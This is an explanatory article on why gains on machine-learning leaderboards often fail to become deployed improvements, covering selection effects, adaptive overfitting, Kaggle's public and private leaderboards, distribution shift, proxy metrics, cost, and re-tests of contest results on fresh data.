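# Why leaderboard gains often fail to become deployed improvements

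## What a leaderboard measures and what deployment requires

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their score on a benchmark or in a competition. Leaderboards have guided the field since the late 1980s, and their results are now cited well outside it. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes technology executives reciting their company's score on a multiple-choice test to shareholders. A top-ranked system is sometimes more useful to people, as its rank suggests, but it can also bring them little or no benefit. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a system's results in tests before release and its usefulness or risk in the world. The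 gap matters as much for safety benchmarks, which measure harmful behaviour, dangerous capability or resistance to misuse, as it does for tests of skill.

### Training data, test set and metric

Modern benchmarks began with DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had funded years of work on tasks such as translation and object recognition but found it hard to tell whether the work was making progress. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the agency turned to concrete problems, released data for building models, and scored the models on data their builders had not seen. Such a benchmark has four components: a problem that defines what the system must predict, a dataset split into training and test data, a metric, and a public leaderboard.

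The two parts of the dataset are the training data, from which the system learns, and the test set, which developers keep out of training to estimate how the system does on new cases. A large model can memorise its training examples, and its score on those then doesn't show how it will do on new ones. Both parts should also come from the same source because, as Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, a model picks up correlations and has no mechanism for separating the causal ones from the accidental. If the test cases share a source with the training cases, the same correlations hold in both, and the test score is a fair estimate for further cases from that source, though it may not hold for cases from elsewhere.

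Suppose a company's phone app uses classifier A to tell growers whether a leaf is diseased, and a rival team offers classifier B. On a test set of 1,000 labelled photographs, A gets 900 right and B gets 910, so a leaderboard that measures accuracy shows A at 90% and B at 91%.

In symbols, the score of a model f is an average over the n test items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The test error is therefore 0.10 for A and 0.09 for B. The company would rather know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average of ℓ over all the photographs the same source could supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three requirements for using the test error to estimate the expected error: the model must be independent of the test data, the test items must be independent draws from one distribution,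 and there must be enough of them.

The number of test cases needed depends on the error rate. *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024), a guide for contest organisers, gives a rule of thumb of 100/E test cases, where E is the error rate the organisers expect of the winner. For an error rate of 10%, that comes to 1,000, exactly the size of the leaf test. Even so, a score of 90% on 1,000 photographs has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, nearly as large as B's lead.

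### Competitions and their two leaderboards

In a competition, independent teams work on the same problem in parallel for a limited time, and an objective scoring function ranks them. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, is perhaps the most famous example. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023), a guide to what organisers should do after a contest, reproduces a comparison of competitions and benchmarks. It lists competitions as a way to collect solutions quickly, usually over several phases, and benchmarks as a way to keep evaluating fairly over a long period, often with no end date.

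Entrants in a competition can usually submit many times and see a score each time. That feedback is useful, but acting on it breaks the requirement that the model be independent of the test data. A team that tries 200 variants of B and keeps the top scorer has selected partly for skill and partly for a lucky fit to those photographs. Adaptive overfitting is the inflation of scores caused by developers changing a system in response to earlier scores on the same test set. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), express it as the difference between a model's average loss over the whole distribution and its average loss on the test set.

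Kaggle, a large competition platform, guards against this by splitting the test set into public and private parts. It shuffles the items together and releases them without labels, so that entrants should not know which are which. Entrants submit predictions for every item. The server scores both parts but posts only the public score, on the public leaderboard, while the contest runs. Before the deadline, each entrant picks a few submissions for final scoring, usually two according to Packt's *The Kaggle Book*. Kaggle reveals the private leaderboard only after the contest closes, and it checks for rule-breaking before making the ranking official. If the 1,000 leaf photographs were the public part of such a contest, B's 91% would not count toward the final ranking.

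Most research benchmarks keep no part of the test set hidden. Researchers put test sets on the internet, even though statistical theory called for what Hardt describes as "locking test sets in a vault".

### What counts as a deployed improvement

Here, a deployed improvement is a better outcome for the users of a running system than they get now, net of what the improvement costs to build and run. The growers already have A, so B has to beat A in the app.

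*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a closely related quantity, utility, defined as the change in a person's capability to reach a goal caused by using the system. It treats capability as a list of separate indicators, such as decision quality and retention of learning, because a single number can hide one group's loss behind another's gain. In its hypothetical example, an organisation is choosing a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that engineers close tickets 32% faster and that the assistant scores 89% on pass@k, the share of programming problems for which at least one of k generated solutions passes the benchmark's tests. Neither figure separates the effects on senior engineers, junior engineers, security staff, managers and the software's eventual users, who each want something different from the tool.

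Mondal and Bhardwaj's utility leaves out the price. For the leaf app the full sum is:

net gain = (outcome with B − outcome with A) − (extra cost of building and running B)

The leaderboard supplies none of these terms directly. As Freiesleben and Zezulka describe it, a measurement supports an inference only when combined with further assumptions. The inference that replacing A with B will be a deployed improvement requires four assumptions.

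### The four conditions

1. The gain is real on new data of the same kind.
2. The gain survives distribution shift, a difference between the data developers tested on and the data the system meets in use.
3. The metric tracks what users need.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost.

Each can fail while the other three hold.

Both classifiers may score 90% on another 1,000 photographs from the same collection. B's ten extra right answers could have come from luck, repeated tries on the test set, or contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

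Now suppose B keeps its lead on every new batch from that collection. The laboratory that made the collection photographed leaves on white card under steady light, but growers take their pictures outdoors, with soil and thumbs in the frame. If B's lead depended on fine vein detail that only the laboratory pictures show, B loses that lead on the growers' pictures.

Accuracy counts all errors equally, though some matter more to growers than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 leaves are diseased. A misses 20 of them and raises 80 false alarms, while B misses 50 and raises 40. B ranks higher because it makes 90 errors to A's 100, but growers who rely on B leave 30 more diseased plants untreated. Escalante and colleagues call ignoring such differences a common mistake in contest design. In their medical example, sending a sick patient home may do more harm than asking a healthy one to take another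 test.

A more accurate model can meet every other requirement and still cost too much to deploy. B may be an ensemble, a system that combines the predictions of several models, here ten networks each as large as A. If A costs a tenth of a cent per photograph, B costs a cent. Processing 1,000 photographs then costs $10 instead of $1, and the extra $9 buys ten more right answers at 90 cents each. Engineers also have to install and maintain ten networks instead of one.

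The conditions can be partly met, and the shortfalls add up. A lead of ten correct answers per 1,000 photographs might shrink to seven on fresh data and four in deployment. Running all ten networks would then cost $2.25 per additional correct answer.

A metric can weight errors appropriately and still fail to track users' needs. Accuracy in the leaf test is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about, which here is the harvest. Developers use proxies because the real outcome is slow or expensive to observe. Machine translation researchers often score translations with an automatic formula called BLEU because human judges take longer and cost more. When a benchmark is said to measure something broad, such as reasoning or intelligence, the concern is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring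 what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, explains that if a test of "intelligence" has high construct validity, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent, but if it doesn't, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading.

Scoring rules can create small differences between what a leaderboard measures and what deployment requires. The ImageNet challenge, an image-recognition contest with 1,000 categories, let each system name five categories per picture and counted the answer as correct if the official label was among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a system could earn full marks on a picture of a miniature schnauzer by guessing that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. A system that guessed two other schnauzer breeds, an Irish terrier and two objects from the street scene around the dog would score zero.

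### Internal and external validity

Researchers had terms for much of this before language models dominated leaderboards. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation failures across machine learning and sorted the failures into those of internal and external validity. It distinguishes a learning problem, which is one dataset plus one metric, from a task, which is the abstract aim, such as "recognise diseased leaves". A comparison has internal validity if it is sound within a single learning problem, and external validity if its result carries over to other learning problems and to the task itself.

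Overfitting from a reused test set, wrong labels and test sets too small to separate two models all threaten internal validity. Liao and colleagues trace failures of external validity to either the data or the metric, so the term covers both distribution shift and how well the metric fits the need. Neither kind of validity covers cost, so a model can win a comparison that is sound on its own dataset and holds on every other, yet still be too expensive to run.

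Unequal tuning, one of the internal failures on the list, does not fit the four conditions neatly. Suppose B's team tuned B for months and ran A on its default settings. B's lead may well persist on fresh photographs, so the trained classifier passes, but the claim that B's design is better does not, because A might have caught up with the same tuning. Whether the gain is real therefore depends on whether someone wants to use the finished system or the method behind it.

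### Using the entry and using the idea

Organisations run leaderboards for several reasons, and getting a system that is ready to install is only one of them. The most obvious is to compare systems. Cohn observes in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* that having an outside party set the same test for every system gives a relatively objective measure of the state of the art. Cohn adds that announcing a competition is enough to draw researchers to a problem, partly for the kudos and the help to their careers, and that one round's failures set the goals for the next. Escalante and colleagues distinguish contests by the sponsor's aim, which may be to find people to hire, compare algorithms for a known bottleneck, discover new methods, win publicity, or put a new tool or dataset in front of data scientists. They advise organisers to decide early whether they want answers to scientific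 questions or models that will transfer easily to production, where they must be robust, monitored and maintained.

A contest can succeed even if nobody ever runs the winning entry. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks, Practical issues* (2024), a chapter on funding and publicising contests, describes the usual sequence, in which people compete, take credit for winning and then publish their solutions so that the whole community can move on. Publishing the solutions spreads the methods behind them. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training, was adopted because it improved results on ImageNet, and an engineer can use it without using the system that first achieved those results.

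"The entry was used" and "the idea was used" are separate claims that need separate evidence. A sponsor's production records can establish whether the entry went into service, while evidence that the idea spread is found in later papers and other people's systems. The four conditions apply to both claims, with different results. For example, B as submitted may be too expensive and too dependent on laboratory light. But if the company uses one training trick from B to train a single small network on growers' own photographs, the gain may carry over and cost almost nothing.

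### Which evidence can test which condition

Offline evaluation means scoring a system on stored data. Online evaluation measures the system's effect on real users, usually through an A/B test, which randomly selects who gets the new system. External validation lies between the two and tests a finished system on data from a place or period not used in its development. No single method covers all four conditions.

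| Kind of evidence | Real on new data | Survives shift | Metric tracks need | Worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical theory | Predicts the likely inflation | No | No | No |
| Private leaderboard from the same source | Yes | No | No | No |
| Newly collected test set or external validation | Mixed with shift | Yes | Only with a new metric | No |
| Audit of test questions and answers | Yes, for contamination | No | In part | No |
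| Measurement of computing and labour | No | No | No | Cost side only |
| Sponsor's account of what it used | Only if it gives reasons | Only if it gives reasons | Only if it gives reasons | Often |
| Randomised trial with users | Jointly | Jointly | Yes, if it measures the outcome itself | Only if it counts costs |
| Records of a system in use | Jointly | Yes | Yes, if they include outcomes | Sometimes |

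When scores fall on a newly collected test set, the cause may be adaptive overfitting to the old set or a slight difference in the new pictures, and the fall alone doesn't show which. Roelofs and colleagues chose Kaggle data because randomly splitting one test set into public and private parts rules out such a difference. A randomised trial tests every step from model to user at once, so a good result is strong evidence, but a null result doesn't show which step failed. Records of use cover more people and more years than most trials can, and they reveal rare failures that a trial would miss, but they seldom include a comparable group who went without the system.

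## Statistical theory: how picking winners and reusing test sets inflate scores

Two effects can make a gain fail the first of the four conditions, that it be real on new data of the same kind, even when everyone follows the rules. The selection effect is the upward bias in the best of many noisy scores, and it arises even if each team submits once and sees no scores until the end. Adaptive overfitting arises only when teams get feedback from earlier scores. A private leaderboard protects against adaptive overfitting but not the selection effect, since its top score is still the best of many.

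### The best of 500 equal entries

Suppose 500 teams enter a contest, every entry has a true accuracy of 0.90, and the organisers score each entry once on 3,000 test cases. The standard error of each score is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 3,000), or about 0.0055, so roughly 95% of the scores fall between 0.889 and 0.911. The prize goes to the highest. The highest of 500 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, which gives

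expected winning score ≈ 0.90 + 3.04 × 0.0055 ≈ 0.917

On new cases, the winner will average 0.90, like the other entries. A sponsor whose current system also has a true accuracy of 0.90 would see a lead of 1.7 percentage points, but paying to switch would not improve accuracy.

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, calculated the expected top score when all entries are equally accurate. With 3,000 test cases and a true accuracy of 0.90, the best of 100 independent entries scores 0.9135 on average, the best of 1,000 scores 0.9173 and the best of 5,000 scores 0.9196. The inflation grows slowly with the number of entries and shrinks with a larger test set. With 10,000 cases, the best of 1,000 averages only 0.9096. Having many entries can also hide real progress. On the 3,000-case test, a new entry with a true accuracy of about 0.911, significantly better than any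 of the 1,000 by the usual standard, would match their expected top score only one time in ten.

Rare conditions make the problem worse. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 classifiers that all had a true AUC of 0.90, where AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Only 51 of the 3,000 test cases were positive, the same proportion as in a Kaggle contest on skin cancer. The best score averaged 0.956 because the scores depended so heavily on those 51 cases.

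Real entries are not independent. Teams train on the same data and often start from the same published models, so they tend to fail on the same cases. Errors that all entries share move every score together and give no entry an advantage. If ρ is the correlation between any two entries' errors, only the remainder can produce a lucky winner:

expected inflation ≈ 3.04 × 0.0055 × √(1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.75 halves the inflation to about 0.8 points. Møllersen and Holsbø estimated a correlation of 0.36 for leading ImageNet models, which lowers the expected top score among 1,000 entries from 0.9173 to 0.9140. But a test set may happen to be easy for every model, and in their simulation this shared luck roughly doubled the standard deviation of the winning score.

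Entries also differ in skill, and a weak entry seldom wins by luck. Møllersen and Holsbø kept the correlation and the best true accuracy of 0.90, but spread the true accuracies over a range of 2.5 points. The top score then averaged 0.9101, an inflation of one point, compared with 1.7 in the simplest model. They also applied a correction to a 2024 Kaggle contest on predicting obesity risk, which had 3,558 teams and 13,840 test cases. The top score was 0.9116, and they estimated the best true accuracy at about 0.905, though nobody knows the true value for a real contest.

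### Does the winner win by luck?

In *AI competitions don’t produce useful models* (2019), the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner illustrates the selection effect with someone who claims to own a magic coin and offers eight heads in ten flips as proof. A fair coin passes that test about 5% of the time. If 100 people each try it, around five will believe they hold a magic coin, and the chance that at least one will is above 99%, even though each ran a single honest test. He argues that a contest winner may have been lucky in the same way.

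Oakden-Rayner's main example is a contest to outline collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The organisers ranked entries by Dice score, which measures the overlap between the outlined and true areas, from 0 to 1. First and second place differed by 0.0014. According to a sample-size calculator, confirming that lead would take 920,000 cases, but the contest had at most 3,200. Oakden-Rayner then allowed for about 500 submissions from 351 teams with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This raised the number of cases needed to 2.6 million. By Oakden-Rayner's estimate, the winner was reliably better only than the entries from 192nd place down.

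He added a disclaimer that the statistics illustrate a concept and are "wrong in the right direction". His figures match the textbook formula for comparing two proportions near 0.87 in two separate groups of patients, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest error is that this formula treats chance variation in the two systems' scores as independent, although every system in a contest is tested on the same cases.

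In a small example, entries P and Q are scored on the same 3,000 test cases. P gets 2,700 right and Q gets 2,715, a lead of half a percentage point.

| | Q right | Q wrong |
|---|---|---|
| P right | 2,695 | 5 |
| P wrong | 20 | 280 |

P and Q were tested on the same patients and scored the same on 2,975 of the cases. Q did better on 20 of the other 25. If the two were equally good, each of those 25 would be a coin flip, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time. A paired test like this needs only about 2,600 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a lead of this size. If P and Q had been tested on separate groups of patients, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.77 points, more than the lead itself, and the same chance of detection would take about 55,000 cases per entry.

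However, P and Q are unusually alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Disagreement on 15% of cases instead of 38% cuts the number of cases needed by a factor of about 2.5. That would reduce Oakden-Rayner's 920,000 to roughly 370,000, still far more than any contest has. Dice scores vary continuously, so the true figure depends on how much two entries' overlaps differ from one X-ray to the next, which the leaderboard does not show. Q's result would also not survive a Bonferroni correction for 500 entries.

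In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) ran paired tests on submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality. They compared the top submission on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine on 8,400 private cases. After correction, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first. This supports Oakden-Rayner's point that contests often cannot separate the top few places.

His title does not follow from that. Failing to prove that first place beats second is not evidence that either is bad. His coins are also all fair, whereas entries differ in skill. Suppose the true accuracies of the 500 entries have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.0055, equal to that of the noise. The winner would then score about 0.924 and have a true accuracy of about 0.912, so half of its lead over the average entry would be real. Even by Oakden-Rayner's unpaired method, the winner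 of a pneumonia-detection contest with 3,000 images and 350 teams was significantly better than everyone from 30th place down. A sponsor should discount the winning score and ignore small margins at the top, but the winner is still a sensible entry to pick.

### Why feedback uses up a test set

So far nobody has learned anything from a score. Suppose developers fix a list of k models before anyone tests them on n cases. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, combined with adding up the risk over all k models, gives

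probability that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 3,000 test cases and a 5% risk that at least one score falls outside the margin, 500 models can all be scored to within 4.1 points, and a million models to within 5.4. For k models and n cases, the error is of order √(log k / n). Because it grows so slowly with k, one test set can serve an enormous number of models. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a sharper calculation by Mania and colleagues shows that 257,397 models with an accuracy of 75.6% can all be scored to within one point with 95% probability.

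The guarantee requires the list of models to be fixed in advance, but in practice a developer looks at the first score before building the second model. A score on n cases can take n + 1 values, so it could lead to any of n + 1 second models. By round k, the developer could have submitted any of up to (n + 1)^(k−1) models, and the guarantee has to cover all of them. Replacing k with that number turns the error from √(log k / n) into roughly √(k/n), because the number's logarithm grows roughly in proportion to k. This error becomes as large as the score itself once k approaches n. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) repeats the warning from earlier theory that results no longer indicate quality when models far outnumber test cases.

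### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Blum and Hardt showed that an entrant can actually reach this error. Their attacker has a yes-or-no task, never looks at the data and builds no model:

1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Record the score of each list.
3. Throw away every list that scores below 50%.
4. For each case, take the label that most of the remaining lists give, and submit the result.

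With 4,000 labels behind the leaderboard, a random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The lists that survive step 3 average about 50.6%, and the vote combines their small advantages over chance. If the attacker submits 1,000 lists and keeps 500, about 253 votes are correct on any one label on average, compared with 250 by chance, with a standard deviation of 11. The majority is therefore right about 61% of the time. The gain over 50% grows in proportion to √(k/n).

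Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 labels, of which the public leaderboard used 4,000. The attacker's score rose on those 4,000 but stayed at chance on the other 8,000, because the feedback never depended on them. The attacker does not need to know which cases count towards the leaderboard. Scores accurate to within about 1/√n are enough, where n is the number of public labels. That is 0.016 here, and Kaggle published scores to five decimal places.

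Few entrants submit random labels, but an honest analyst can get a similar result by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 variables, 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, which are kept out of training. All the variables are noise and the labels are coin flips. The analyst looks for variables that correlate with the label in the training data, keeps those whose correlation has the same sign in the holdout, and combines the strongest 500 into a classifier. It scores over 63% on the holdout, although its true accuracy is 50%. This happens even though checking every variable on separate data looks like careful practice.

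### Two remedies and their prices

Both remedies work by giving out less information about the test set.

As a remedy, Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard rule called the Ladder. The server keeps each team's best score. When a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the server posts the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. An attacker then learns almost nothing from submitting random lists, because nearly all of them get the same reply. If the margin is one percentage point, a team's posted score can improve at most about 100 times, however often the team submits, so a developer could have received far fewer different sequences of feedback than under the ordinary rule.

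The posted best score is guaranteed to stay within an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best true score, whatever strategy entrants use, so the number of submissions again matters only through a logarithm. However, entrants get no score for a submission that doesn't improve enough, so they can't tell whether it fell just short or did far worse, and small real gains go unrecorded. Because of the cube root, halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as many test cases, compared with four times as many for a fixed list of models. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds, so ten false accounts call for about ten times the data.

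Choosing the margin in advance is hard, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it from the data. It compares each submission with the team's previous best using a paired test, and posts a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. They call the test a heuristic because repeated use invalidates its usual error rate. It withstood a version of the voting attack that they had adapted to exploit it. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from the photo-quality contest under this rule, and the only change in the private leaderboard's top ten was a swap between sixth and eighth place.

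The remedy of Dwork and colleagues, the reusable holdout, is for an analyst who wants to check many ideas. The analyst has full access to the training data, but a program stands between the analyst and the holdout. For each question, such as the accuracy of a certain model, the program does the following:

1. It computes the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training answer.
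3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is empty, it stops answering.

When an analyst's ideas hold up on the holdout, the analyst learns only that they do. The noise comes from differential privacy, which protects personal records by limiting how much any one record can affect a published result. Here the noise keeps the answers from depending too closely on the particular cases in the holdout. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) notes that an analyst can use the method without understanding differential privacy.

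With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can be exponential in the size of the holdout, provided that few of them expose overfitting. The number that can do so grows only with the square of the holdout's size, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative. The method also gives noisy answers, eventually stops, and needs more data. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, a tolerance of four points and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof require more than 100 million holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their simulation. With 10,000 cases, the program still kept the analyst from mistaking noise for signal, and when they planted 20 useful variables, the analyst built a good classifier.

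Both remedies require someone to keep the test labels private, so they cannot help when a benchmark's test set is on the internet and any developer can compute an exact score as often as they like.

### Separating the two mechanisms in automated search

Software now does much of the trying and choosing that developers once did by hand, so researchers can measure the two mechanisms separately. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) studied programs that choose both a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. It compared random search, which draws each candidate without regard to earlier results, with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. Each method ran 100 times on each of 64 datasets, trying 250 candidates per run.

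The study measured each candidate's overfitting as the amount by which its score on the validation set, the data that guided the search, exceeded its score on separate test data. Under random search, later candidates should be no more overfitted than earlier ones, so any inflation in the final choice's score comes from selection alone. If candidates become more overfitted as the search goes on, the search is adapting to the validation set. With Bayesian optimisation, later candidates were significantly more overfitted on 41 of the 48 classification datasets, but on only 3 of the 16 datasets where the task was to predict a number.

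On a dataset of 48,842 records, with 500 used for validation, the candidate that Bayesian optimisation chose scored 2.2 points too high. The average candidate from its last rounds, before a winner was picked, scored about 0.8 points too high. Across the 29 two-class datasets, the chosen candidate scored 3.3 points too high on average.

More validation data reduced overfitting proportionally more for random search than for Bayesian optimisation. With 100 validation cases, Bayesian optimisation's choices were 1.1 times as overfitted as random search's, and with 5,000 cases they were 3.3 times as overfitted. Selection noise shrinks as the validation set grows, and adaptation accounts for more of the remaining overfitting. Bayesian optimisation still found more accurate models, so a team that rejected it because of its more inflated scores would end up with a worse system.

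Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of tuning on the test set, against the textbook rule. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they drew 30 random configurations, then picked one by its validation score and one by its test score. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, picking by test score added between 0.08 and 0.18 points. On a much smaller set of sentence pairs, it added between 1.0 and 1.6 points. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods gave the same result, almost always because one configuration was best on both sets. The ranking of eight model designs on CIFAR-10 did not change.

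Fregonara and colleagues call this inflation adaptive overfitting, but it is better described as a selection effect, because random search never adapts. They acknowledge that a search method that learns from its scores could do more damage. Their result suggests that an occasional lapse by one team is fairly harmless, but they measured only one search at a time, so it doesn't show what happens to a test set that a whole field has used for a decade.

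### Worst cases and ordinary developers

The √(k/n) error describes a developer who extracts as much as possible from every score. Ordinary developers do not, and there are several explanations for why their test sets last longer. Mania and colleagues argue that models are often similar, and a new model that makes nearly the same errors as the last one gives the developer little new noise to exploit. By accounting for the agreement among ImageNet models, they could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models, and for about 100 million models under a stronger assumption about how errors overlap. Blum and Hardt suggest that many developers follow the Ladder without knowing it, because they check only whether a new model clearly beats the old one. Tasks with many classes are also harder to overfit, and Schröder and colleagues found less adaptive overfitting on such datasets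 than on those with two classes.

The formulas therefore give an upper limit on how much scores can be inflated. Only data can show how close real contests come to that limit, and Roelofs and colleagues set out to measure this on Kaggle. The formulas also assume that new cases come from the same source as the test set, so they apply only to the first of the four conditions.

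## Competition results re-tested on fresh data

Researchers test how close real contests come to the theoretical limit by re-scoring existing systems on data not used to build them. Re-testing on new data from the same source checks only the first condition, that a gain be real on new data of the same kind. Re-testing on data from another hospital, year or collection also checks the second, that the gain survive distribution shift.

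### Public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests

Kaggle competitions allow the cleanest re-test because most of their test sets are split at random into public and private parts. Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline. Of these, 34 used plain accuracy as the metric. For each submission, they compared the public score with the private score, since adaptive overfitting would make the public score higher.

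Across all submissions, public and private accuracy rose together and stayed close to equal in 33 of the 34 accuracy contests. If entrants had been overfitting heavily, public accuracy would have kept climbing while private accuracy stalled. Results were more mixed among the top 10% of submissions, which had the most opportunity to adapt. In two of the four contests with the most submissions, public and private accuracy in this top group differed visibly, by about one percentage point. Public accuracy was higher than private accuracy in one of them, on predicting insurance purchases. It was lower in the other, on speech recognition, and overfitting cannot explain a gap in that direction.

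These deviations are far smaller than the theoretical worst case of √(k/n) for k submissions and n public cases. The busiest contest, on predicting voting outcomes, had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public cases. A single developer who made all of those submissions and exploited every score could in theory produce an error of around 38 points. For the speech contest, with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public cases, the formula gives more than 100 points, so it places no limit on the error.

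Roelofs and colleagues also checked whether the remaining differences could be due to chance. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split of the whole test set would produce a difference at least as large. Large differences were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first attempt, as adaptive overfitting would produce. Some adaptive overfitting probably did occur, but the calculation gives each submission its own random split, although they all shared one. Also, with nearly 200,000 test cases, even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

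In five accuracy contests, public scores were on average more than two points higher than private ones. In the contest with the largest gap, the organisers confirmed that they had not split the data purely at random. Three others had very small test sets, one with 90 public cases and two with 209 and 100 private cases. The fifth had about 4,000 cases, but these were brain recordings from only seven people, so they held far less independent information than their number suggests. Nearly all the large gaps came from contests run for classes, which may get less quality control than those with prize money. Based on the accuracy contests, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

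The result covers only part of the first condition. An average over thousands of submissions is weak evidence about the top one, and the winner's private score is still subject to the selection effect. The study also left out contests where the task is to predict a number.

### Rebuilt test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Developers had compared models on the same public ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures for years, with no private leaderboard to check the results. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues therefore built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. A 12-point drop would take a model from 24 errors per 100 pictures to 36, an increase of 50%.

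However, the order of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The models with the highest old scores lost the least accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with adaptive overfitting, because those models came out of the longest period of tuning and should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that the models failed to generalize even to that small change.

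*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) traced much of the extra difficulty to how the new ImageNet pictures were chosen. Both versions of ImageNet relied on selection frequency, the share of human annotators who agree that a picture fits its label. Recht and colleagues matched the new set to the old on this measure. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, then 40% of the new ones should too. But each picture's selection frequency was estimated from a limited number of annotators, and the study showed that matching these noisy estimates can leave the true values different.

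Suppose ten annotators judge each picture. Clear pictures have a true selection frequency of 0.9, and ambiguous ones 0.6. The old test set has already been filtered and is 90% clear, while the pool of new candidates is half clear and half ambiguous. Among the old pictures that exactly eight annotators accepted, about 94% are clear pictures that happened to get one fewer acceptance than expected, and the average true frequency is 0.88. Among the new pictures with eight acceptances, only 62% are clear, and the average is 0.78. The new pictures are therefore harder on average, even though both groups have the same measured selection frequency.

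After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Adaptive overfitting could account for some of the remainder, and so could other differences between the two sets. Someone who chose between models by their ImageNet scores would have chosen well, but the scores were a poor guide to how many errors to expect. The episode also shows how hard it is to collect "new data of the same kind" except by a random split.

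### Medical contests with small test sets

Medical-imaging contests usually have far fewer test cases, and their results are much less stable. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, studied eight Kaggle contests, five on diagnosis and three on outlining structures in scans. They compared the winner's lead over the entry at the top-10% mark with evaluation noise, which they measured as how much the difference between public and private scores varied across entries.

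In five contests, including those on lung cancer, schizophrenia, prostate cancer and bleeding inside the skull, the noise was larger than the winner's lead. In a sixth, on the collapsed lungs that Oakden-Rayner wrote about, scores fell from the public set to the private set by more than the winner's lead. Varoquaux and Cheplygina attribute this to overfitting, although they note that a difference between the two sets can also cause such a shift. The lead exceeded the noise in only two contests, one on COVID-19 abnormalities and one on outlining nerves.

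The count is rough. The noise measure includes random variation from two test sets, while the final ranking depends on only one, so the comparison is somewhat biased against winners. The selection effect biases it the other way by inflating their lead. Even where the noise was larger than the lead, the winner may be a good system, but a hospital would have little reason to pay more for it than for the entry at the top-10% mark.

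Most biomedical contests are smaller than anything on Kaggle. In *Is the winner really the best?*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) reviewed 150 of them, comprising 549 tasks, and found a median of 20 test cases per task. For the outlining tasks from 2015, they recalculated the rankings on many alternative test sets, each formed by drawing cases at random from the original, with repeats allowed (bootstrapping). When they ranked teams by Dice score, a measure of overlap, the winner reliably kept first place in only 21% of tasks. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could each have come first if a single case had been removed.

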